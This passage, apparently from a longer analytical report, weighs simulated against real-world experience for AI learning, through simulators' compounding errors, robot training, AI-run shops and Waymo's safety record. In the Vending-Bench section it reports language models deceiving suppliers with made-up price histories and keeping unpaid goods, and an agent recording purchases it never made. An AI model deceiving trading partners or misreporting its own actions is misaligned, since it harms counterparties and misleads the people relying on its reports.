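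Practicing against a copy of itself may also prepare a program poorly for negotiating with people. Both sides can gain in a negotiation, and the two copies may settle into habits that fail with people who don't share them. Such practice is good preparation for strangers in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everybody.

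### How small errors add up

No simulator of a ward or a shop will be exact, so developers need to know how much a small error matters. A result called the simulation lemma gives a limit, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step earns between 0 and *r*. Suppose also that at every step the simulator has at most a probability ε of sending the task somewhere that reality would not have sent it. Then for any fixed plan, the difference between its simulated and its real earnings is at most

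ε × r × T(T − 1) / 2.

If a shop earns between nothing and $100 a day, and a simulator of it goes wrong on 1 day in 100, a plan's simulated and real earnings can differ by at most 0.01 × 100 × 45 = $45 over 10 days, out of a possible $1,000. Over 100 days, they can differ by up to 0.01 × 100 × 4,950 = $4,950, out of a possible $10,000. A plan that earns the full $10,000 in simulation might therefore earn only about half of that in reality, even though the simulator is right about each following day 99 percent of the time.

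As with systems that copy an expert, the square appears because one early error can spoil every later step. The true worst case is somewhat better than this, because a simulated shop can go off course for the first time only once. Allowing for that lowers the $4,950 to about $3,660. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) likewise proves a limit that grows more slowly than ε. Many errors also fade. Getting Tuesday's crisp sales wrong hardly matters a month later, but a simulated ward that misses an infection may be wrong about the patient from then on.

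Simulators trained from data often do worse than the formula suggests. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers an explanation. Developers commonly train such a simulator to predict something close to what happened next, but the theory requires it to get the probabilities right. If a delivery always comes on either Monday or Friday, a simulator that predicts Wednesday is always within two days of the actual date, but a plan that relies on a Wednesday delivery will fail every week.

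The lemma also applies to a plan chosen in advance, but developers use simulators to search for good plans. If they try a thousand and keep the one with the highest simulated earnings, they will tend to pick one that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. A powerful learner makes this problem worse because it is better at finding those mistakes.

### Working with an imperfect simulator

One remedy is to keep simulations short. The *Survey* notes that some researchers start from real situations and simulate fewer than ten steps ahead, before errors build up. This works only if there are enough real situations to start from.

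Developers can also vary the simulator at random, a method called domain randomisation. Nobody knows exactly how slippery a floor is or how quickly a robot's motor responds, so developers train the robot in thousands of simulated worlds with different values for each. A robot that copes with all of them should cope with reality too, because reality looks like one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. But the real hand succeeded on only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles. Randomisation also protects only against errors in quantities that the developers thought to vary. The builders of the early gas lasers, for example, would presumably have varied the shape of the electrodes but not the inductance of the transformer.

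Developers can also correct a simulator with real data. They run the real robot, record where its movements differ from the simulated ones, adjust the simulator and train again. This still requires real experience, but often much less than learning the whole task in reality would.

The most ambitious approach is to learn the simulator itself, usually from video. This simulator, often called a world model, is a network that predicts what will happen next, given what the camera sees and what the robot does. Ordinary video shows how objects fall and roll, but it doesn't record the commands a robot would need to move them, so developers add some recordings from robots. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. It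 chose movements by comparing their predicted results with a picture of the goal.

### Robots that practised in simulation

Simulation has worked best for teaching robots to move their bodies. BeyondMimic, a 2025 system from researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, trained a simulated humanoid robot to follow recordings of human movement. The real robot could then sprint, spin in the air and turn cartwheels without any practice in the real world. A cartwheel is relatively easy to simulate because the laws of motion are well known and the robot touches little besides the floor.

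Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiments would develop "any real-world capability purely (or mostly) in a lab". A cartwheel may meet that description, but it is quite different from his examples, which were self-driving, planning a wedding and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

Household work still takes more real data. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The 400 hours are far more than V-JEPA 2's 62 but less than three months of one person's full-time work, so if the need for such data limits progress, it does not limit it much for simple chores.

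In a 2025 project called ASAP, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia used real-world practice to improve a simulator. They trained a humanoid in simulation to jump and kick, had the real robot try the movements, and used recordings of its attempts to correct the simulator where its joints behaved differently from the real ones. After more training in the corrected simulator, the robot followed the intended movements more closely than with randomisation alone. But the attempts overheated the motors and damaged two robots. The researchers limited the real-world correction to the ankles, because correcting every joint would have taken more recordings than they could practically collect. The project shows, on a small scale, both the difficulties of gaining real-world experience that Narayanan emphasises and how much a little of it can help.

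Grasping remains difficult even in simulation. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs for each task. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine steered perfectly around packages in a warehouse, but none put a single item of laundry into a washing machine. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms. The test ran entirely in simulation, so a difference between simulation and reality cannot explain these failures.

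A poor result with a real robot doesn't always mean that the model lacks practice either. In another test, GPT-6 Astra used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright, and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Researchers then gave the same model better control software, which let it change speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts with the new software, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though ten attempts is a small sample.

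### A small shop, simulated and real

Running a small shop involves people and money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had language models do it both in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each run took 5 to 10 hours and could cover months of simulated business.

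An equation determined what customers bought in this world. For each product, a language model supplied a normal price, a normal level of sales and a measure of how strongly buyers react to price. If that measure is −2, for example, a price 10 percent above normal cuts sales by about 20 percent. The program then adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and added random noise. A language model also wrote the suppliers' emails, using information about real wholesalers.

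The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,218 in cash and inventory. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

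Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, lost money. Some of the problems resembled those in the bad simulated runs. The model referred to a conversation with an employee who did not exist, and at one point claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. This kind of breakdown had already appeared in a simulation that involved no people.

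The simulation represented customers with an equation, which couldn't ask for discounts or make offers, so it didn't test how the model would respond to either. Anthropic's staff asked for discounts constantly, and the model handed out discount codes and gave some products away. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts, then brought them back within days. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and the model sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

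Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, when weekly losses became rare. The model could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes and calls it a rediscovery of bureaucracy. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

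Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run a shop in either phase. Instead, people noticed the mistakes made in the first month and wrote new instructions and tools for the second phase. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of products improving through use, though it took months rather than decades. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from these changes, because the models were also better and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

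New problems kept appearing. The model and its chief executive were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions that a customer would buy in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the model tried to hire that person as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system in their newsroom talked it into giving away all its stock. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

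Andon Labs then made the simulation more like the real shop. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard in September 2026, with an average of about $15,500 after a simulated year. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

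Some of the simulated profits might not be achievable with real suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier might sue or warn other suppliers, but a simulated one can do only what its makers have provided for. A model trained to maximise its earnings in such a simulation could learn that cheating is profitable.

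Results from real businesses depend heavily on how complicated the business is. A year after the office vending machine opened, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he doubted humans could run it much better. But he has an interest in the technology's success, and he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that shops and cafés are messier. In a trial with about 25 journalists from Fortune magazine, an agent that received dozens of requests at once lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

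In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full shop in San Francisco, with an AI manager called Luna, human staff and a budget of $100,000. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 remained and revenue had reached about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed for using the AI model. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, it also granted every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, says Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. New shops often lose money, and no person has run the same shop on the same terms, so the losses don't show how much worse than a human Luna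 is.

The original simulation was a useful test of whether a model could keep track of stock and cash for months, but it provided little evidence of whether a model could refuse a friendly customer or manage an unreliable employee. Developers have since built more elaborate business simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that cover a supermarket, online shops and several shops that share a warehouse. These may close some of the gaps, but only those that developers know about.

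### What the makers left out

The main objection to simulation as a substitute for experience is that a simulator contains only what its makers know or have recorded. In its best simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found that sales rose at weekends, but only because Backlund and Petersson had written this into the program. No amount of practice there would have revealed that office workers wanted tungsten cubes. The objection is decisive for the untested drug, because whether a simulated patient survives depends only on what somebody already believes about the drug.

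Training the simulator on records doesn't avoid the problem. If a hospital's doctors gave a useful drug mainly to severely ill patients without recording how ill they were, a simulator trained on the hospital's records would predict that the drug raises the risk of death. A system that practised in that simulator would learn to withhold the drug, and more practice would only make it do so more consistently.

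The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a simulator's makers may not know what follows from the facts they put in. The people who programmed the rules of Go did not know the strategies that AlphaZero found. Similarly, if the shop's developers replaced the equation with AI customers and rewarded them for getting products free, these customers might invent tricks that no journalist had thought of, and the shopkeeper could learn to resist them. It is less clear whether those tricks would resemble what real people try.

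Many valuable tasks also need no undiscovered facts. To reconcile a company's accounts, a system has to apply known rules carefully to existing documents. Picking goods in a warehouse requires skill, but the physics is familiar, and developers can use real recordings to correct the simulator's errors. For work like this, the premise that simulation cannot supply the missing knowledge is probably false, or will be once somebody builds a good enough simulator. The premise is much more plausible for new treatments, and for negotiations and policies whose results depend on how people will react to something new. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the economy's work is of each kind.

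Even where real experience is indispensable, simulation means that not every model has to get it firsthand. Once Andon Labs had learned from one real shop that customers demand refunds and deliveries fail, it could add both problems to Vending-Bench 2, where every later model could face them thousands of times without losing a real shop's money.

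## Self-driving cars as the test case

Both sides use driverless cars as an example more than any other. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the cars' slow progress on the consequences of errors, while the AI Futures Project blames inefficient learning. Developers usually need far more miles on the road to prove that a system drives safely than to teach it to drive, but both sides treat the miles as training.

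### How the cars learned

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry traveled a little over 7 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo's first public driverless taxi service began in Phoenix in 2020, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

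During testing, trained safety drivers sat at the wheel, ready to take over. When one did, engineers could work out what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have crashed. They then changed the software, replayed the scene in simulation with variations such as a faster cyclist, and tested the new version on the road, often on busier streets.

This was slow partly because many dangerous situations are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, put Google's test driving from 2009 to 2015 at about 1.3 million miles. If a situation occurs at random once in a million miles, a fleet that drives 1.3 million miles has a 27 percent chance of never encountering it. Waymo now covers that distance in under three days, but Google had only 55 cars at the time of the report, and each needed a trained person inside.

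One bad crash could also end a company's programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, despite having a safety driver on board, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

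Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits all this but doesn't explain the full two decades. A fleet of a thousand cars in 2009, before deep learning transformed object recognition, would have filmed plenty of pedestrians, but engineers would have had no good way to train the cars to recognize them. Some of the delay came from waiting for better methods, and more driving would not have shortened that wait much.

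Waymo gained experience much faster once it could take the safety drivers out. It completed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in early 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind normally reported to police. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's safety data, with about 50 million of those driven from April through June.

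### The record on city streets and freeways

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities. Over 271.3 million miles in five of them, the company counts about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

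Waymo's own staff produced these figures, but the method has passed peer review and an independent study points the same way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, presumably because careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind.

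Some critics think the comparison gives the software too much credit. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so automatic emergency braking may account for much of the difference. The streets are safer whatever the cause. The cars also have some human help. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that remote staff can step in when a car gets into difficulty.

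Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its record is much worse. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing on them. The following spring, its cars drove into construction zones. Waymo stopped the trips in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to fix their software, and gradually resumed the trips in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. Another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. The November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

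CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other unusual situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly, including flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut in San Francisco. A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain most of these well. Drivers' handbooks explain what to do about cones and school buses, and Waymo had known about the construction zones for at least six months. The cars were unreliable in situations that are uncommon and look different each time, which is closer to what Narayanan calls the capability-reliability gap.

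The ban also makes the problem harder to fix. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, but it can no longer run the driverless trips that would have been the fastest way to check whether its corrections worked. This strongly supports the premise that experience builds up slowly when errors have serious consequences, since the ban came before anyone was hurt.

### Three hundred million miles without a fatal crash

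Even a system that learned to drive perfectly in an afternoon would need an enormous number of miles to prove it by driving alone. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. A car has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the distance must be so long that a car with a rate of *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a fatal crash:

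(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then *p* is 1/100,000,000 and the car must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

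That is the easiest of the three standards they considered. The table gives the miles each one requires, with 95 percent confidence throughout.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20 percent, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
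| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every mileage required for injuries but fall short of those required for deaths. Its cars have also been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Counted that way, one fatal crash raises the required mileage from 300 million to about 474 million, and two raise it to about 630 million. But the 11 billion miles apply to a car only 20 percent safer than human drivers, and a much larger advantage would take fewer miles to detect.

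All these calculations assume the car stays the same. Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Strictly speaking, every important update would restart the count of miles. In practice, people assume a new version is at least as safe as the old one, although an update that fixes one problem can cause another.

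Learning to handle rare events is easy to confuse with proving that a car is safe, because the same formula gives the mileage needed to encounter a rare event and to prove a low crash rate. To have a 95 percent chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 3 million miles. But a developer can also learn about the situation by reading about it, simulating it or studying another company's crash, though none of these methods measures a crash rate on real roads.

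They can still provide other evidence of safety, as Kalra and Paddock recommended. Waymo engineers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from a Phoenix suburb in simulation and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. This is good evidence that the cars avoid fatal mistakes that people make, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that people rarely make, such as three cars from one fleet driving into the same construction site.

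Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before releasing them to the public. Regulators let Waymo start on weaker evidence and expand in stages, and it built its record mostly by carrying passengers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in wide use would also learn faster. So how long the process takes depends partly on how much proof a society demands in advance. A system that learned more efficiently would still need as many miles for statistical proof, but people might accept less proof if they had other good reasons to trust it.

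### Entering a new city

The time it took to build the first driverless taxi is a poor guide to how long the next city will take. Google began testing around Phoenix in 2016, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there more than four years later. In Miami, Waymo began preparing in early 2025 and offered its first public rides about a year later, in January 2026. Waymo served four cities by March 2025. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports that those three launches brought the total to 14. In October 2026 the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five existing markets within a week, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

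A new city still takes local work. In Madrid, where Waymo plans to start in 2027, people will first drive the cars to map the streets, and specialists will then supervise tests, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's safety data counts only miles without a human driver, so it doesn't show how much supervised driving each city needed. It does allow a rough check on whether the cars do worse where they have driven less:

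| City | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Austin has the best rate of the five cities, and Atlanta's is slightly better than that of Los Angeles, with about an eighth as many miles. If the cars had to learn each city mainly from driving there, Austin and Atlanta should have the worst rates, so this is fairly good evidence that what the cars learned in one city helped them in another. It is not conclusive, because Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes. The insurance institute's study, which used earlier data, found that Waymo's cars in Austin crashed 4 percent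 more often than human drivers, though its sample was also small. None of the five cities gets much snow, so Denver's winters will be a harder test.

Other companies rely less on detailed local maps. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to drive directly from sensor data. In 2025 it reported that a system trained mainly in Britain drove about as well in the United States after training on about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. At 25 miles an hour, that would be about 12,500 miles, roughly a hundredth of what Google drove in its first six years. But Wayve reported this result itself, and it tested the system with a person ready to take over, which is a much lower standard than running a taxi without a driver.

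Tesla also depends heavily on a learned network, trained on recordings from its customers' cars, and it offers driverless rides in at least six American cities. People outside the company can't easily tell how safe these rides are, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but generally not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

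Simulation could further reduce the need for real driving. In 2021, Waymo reported that it had driven more than 20 billion miles in simulation, about a thousand times the distance it had driven on public roads by then. In 2026, it introduced a learned world model that can generate scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops driverless trucks, has built its whole approach around a simulator. These methods are promising for rare events, but they don't guarantee that a car will understand every situation on the road. Waymo's trouble with construction zones continued for months after it announced the world model.

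Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably read this history as evidence that errors with serious consequences slow learning. Small fleets took a long time to encounter rare situations, and regulators or company owners halted operations after serious failures. Their critics can equally argue that this history describes an early technology, and that later versions need far less local experience. The figures best support the critics when cars move to another city with similar streets, and best support Narayanan and Kapoor when cars move to a different kind of road. Years of freeway testing and millions of miles in cities did not make the cars dependable around construction zones.

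### How far other work resembles driving

Driving is an unusually hard case in one respect, because a car has to act within a fraction of a second and nobody can undo a collision. In much office work, a person can check a system's work before it has any effect. For example, an AI system can draft a thousand insurance decisions while an underwriter corrects the bad ones, so the system can learn from its mistakes without anyone losing money. Its developers can also increase the number of drafts quickly, whereas early driverless fleets had to stay small.

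Proving reliability can also take much less data. If an insurer accepts one serious error in 1,000 claims, the same formula requires about 3,000 checked claims without one, which a large insurer could collect within days. Self-driving cars need the 300 million miles because human drivers so rarely kill anyone, and few office tasks have to meet such a high standard.

In other respects driving is easier than the work that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about most. A crash is usually obvious at once, the physics is familiar, and most of the traffic rules are public. In a hospital, mistakes can also be fatal, but results may take months to appear. Showing that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 100,000 treatment decisions would take about 300,000 decisions without one, and doctors would have to follow each patient long enough to know. Economic policy is harder still, because a government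 cannot repeat a pension reform often enough to gather similar evidence.

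## How much experience a better learner would need

The AI Futures Project answers the comparison between driverless cars and AlphaZero by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. If the real world limited how fast anyone could learn to drive, teenagers would need two decades, as driverless cars have. The cars' slow progress therefore probably reflects how inefficiently current systems learn. For this reason, the AI Futures Project treats data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, as a number for forecasters to estimate. It sees no particular reason for AI to stop at the human level, since people themselves differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude.

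This objection directly challenges the premise that any foreseeable learner will need enough experience for the slowness of gathering it to matter. AI systems certainly have room to learn from less experience. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* that OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota, practised for the equivalent of more than 10,000 years.

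### What a teenager already knows

A teenager learning to drive already has years of relevant experience. At 14 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old has spent about 82,000 hours seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do next. Twenty hours of driving add about 0.02 percent to that.

Evolution may also have helped human learners. To turn a motorcycle right at speed, a rider has to briefly turn the handlebars left, and learners generally do this without instruction and without noticing. Humans didn't evolve to ride motorcycles, so learners are presumably reusing older abilities, such as balance. An AI system starts without such abilities unless its developers provide them.

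Pretraining might substitute for both childhood and evolution. Each child has to live through 16 years, but a developer can train one network on text and video and copy it for every later task. It is unclear how well this substitute works. Wayve's system had learned to drive mainly in Britain, and it still trained on about 500 hours of American driving, 25 times a teenager's 20 hours. By comparison, a British tourist who rents a car in Florida usually adjusts within a day.

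Passable driving is also a low standard. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a robotaxi company has to show that its cars are safer than both, which takes far more miles than learning to drive. The teenager is still a good counterexample to the idea that two decades of work on driverless cars reveal a fixed limit on learning. But the example doesn't show how soon developers could build a learner that efficient, or how much of the teenager's childhood experience they would have to reproduce first.

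### From video games to legal work

In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra described one way to build a learner that needs less experience. Developers would start with today's unreliable agents, add error checking, and train them to notice and correct their own mistakes. Then they would use reinforcement learning in as many areas as possible where it is easy to make many attempts, such as games and code. If the skills carried over, her hypothetical AI lawyer could learn from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. She thought AI companies were attempting something like this and could succeed.

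Cotra and Narayanan agree that this is the companies' strategy, and Narayanan has seen executives say so openly. But he thinks the companies have had to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. Unlike Narayanan, Cotra attributes unreliability to a few abilities that are still below human level, mainly noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. If those reached human level, developers might not need to collect huge amounts of data to make each product dependable.

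Narayanan suspects that better reasoning won't make up for a poor grasp of context. In his toy example, he plays rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot and lets it go first, so he sees its choice and wins every time. When he asks why he is so good at the game, it answers, for example, that he must be reading robot minds, apparently without accounting for the fact that players in a chat take turns. Models in 2025 already varied in how well they handled this, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his doubt than as evidence for it.

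Even 10,000 examples could be easy or hard to collect, depending on the task. A large law firm may have that many contracts in its files, but a lawsuit can take years. Ten thousand lawsuits could run at the same time, but only if 10,000 clients were willing to let a learner handle their cases.

### A head start or a multiplier

Whether Cotra's thousandfold saving is plausible depends on how earlier training changes the learning curve, which relates a system's errors to the number of examples it has seen. Suppose a model with no earlier training misreads a share 4/√*n* of legal documents after *n* examples, which is 40 percent after 100 examples and 10 percent after 1,600. If a pretrained model reaches 10 percent after 100 examples, pretraining has replaced 1,500 examples. Hernandez and colleagues call this quantity "effective data transferred".

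One could describe this as a head start of 1,500 examples or as a multiplier that makes each example worth 16. At 100 examples, the two descriptions are equivalent. But they have very different implications for a system that has to be dependable:

| Errors allowed | Examples needed without pretraining | With a head start of 1,500 | With a multiplier of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 100 | 100 |
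| 5% | 6,400 | 4,900 | 400 |
| 1% | 160,000 | 158,500 | 10,000 |

Cotra's proposal requires a multiplier on learning speed that lasts until the system is good enough to serve real clients. If games provide only a head start, the system will look impressive after a little legal training and then improve almost as slowly as one that never played games.

In 2021 Hernandez and colleagues measured something closer to a head start. They pretrained models on English text, trained them further on programs written in Python, and worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed without the English. For small amounts of Python, the answer was roughly

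D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38,

where *D_T* is the effective data transferred, *D_F* is the amount of Python in the further training, *N* is the number of weights and *k* is a constant. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as it had received. But with ten times as much Python, *D_T* grows only about 1.5 times, so the multiplier drops from 1,000 to about 150. When Python was plentiful, pretraining actually made the smallest models worse.

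Larger models got more from pretraining. By the same formula, having ten times as many weights multiplies *D_T* by about 2.4. Adding other programming languages to the English text also helped, though Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python itself was much better. These are old results for predicting a single programming language, and the researchers didn't know whether the pattern would hold for reinforcement learning.

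*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a more hopeful formula, with different exponents:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E.

Here *L* is the model's error, *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the number of examples of the task itself, and *E* is the error that training cannot remove. More pretraining shrinks the part in brackets. If β were 0.5, halving that part would cut the examples needed to a quarter, however low the target error. This multiplier is limited because the part in brackets can never fall below *G*, the "transfer gap". If the gap between games and law is large, beyond some point another ten million games will barely reduce the number of legal examples needed.

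### Whether practice on code carries over

Both formulas are about prediction, but Cotra's proposal depends on practice. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* showed that skills learned through practice in a card game and navigation tasks can carry over when the rules or images change, but a card game with new rules is much more similar to the original game than a lawsuit is.

Mathematics shows how far practice can take an AI system within one field. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems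 with an exact score to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect the next generation to do so by combining practice with the broad knowledge of language models.

Companies' spending offers some indirect evidence. In a post reproduced as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI companies buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

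The purchases suggest that practice on code had not made models good enough at spreadsheets by then. But a company might buy a spreadsheet environment even if transfer worked fairly well, because direct practice would improve its product sooner. Practice on many different programs could also teach a model how to learn new ones. Researchers could test this by training one model in 100 environments and another in 1,000, then comparing how much practice each needs to learn unfamiliar software.

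In 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood bottles upright with robot arms, which suggests that its general abilities carried over to an unfamiliar kind of work, but it fell far short of a strong human strategy in the simulated vending business. Neither test isolates the effect of practising on code or mathematics. Cotra had looked for good measures of how efficiently models learn new things, but found it hard to confirm that a model didn't already know the material. Narayanan suggested teaching a model a new language from a phrasebook. An existing test was similar, but its endpoint was well short of fluency.

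### Learning after release

An efficient learner also has to keep what it learns. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a main reason why large firms had not transformed their work with AI. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. The next student has to play from the notes, and nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become.

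Patel had spent more than 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts and find clips for his podcast, and he rated the models' work at five out of ten. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to a model, its next suggestions suited his taste better, but this improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, a coding agent, condensed long sessions into notes, but the notes often left out the reason for an improvement he had worked out with it, and it then undid the improvement.

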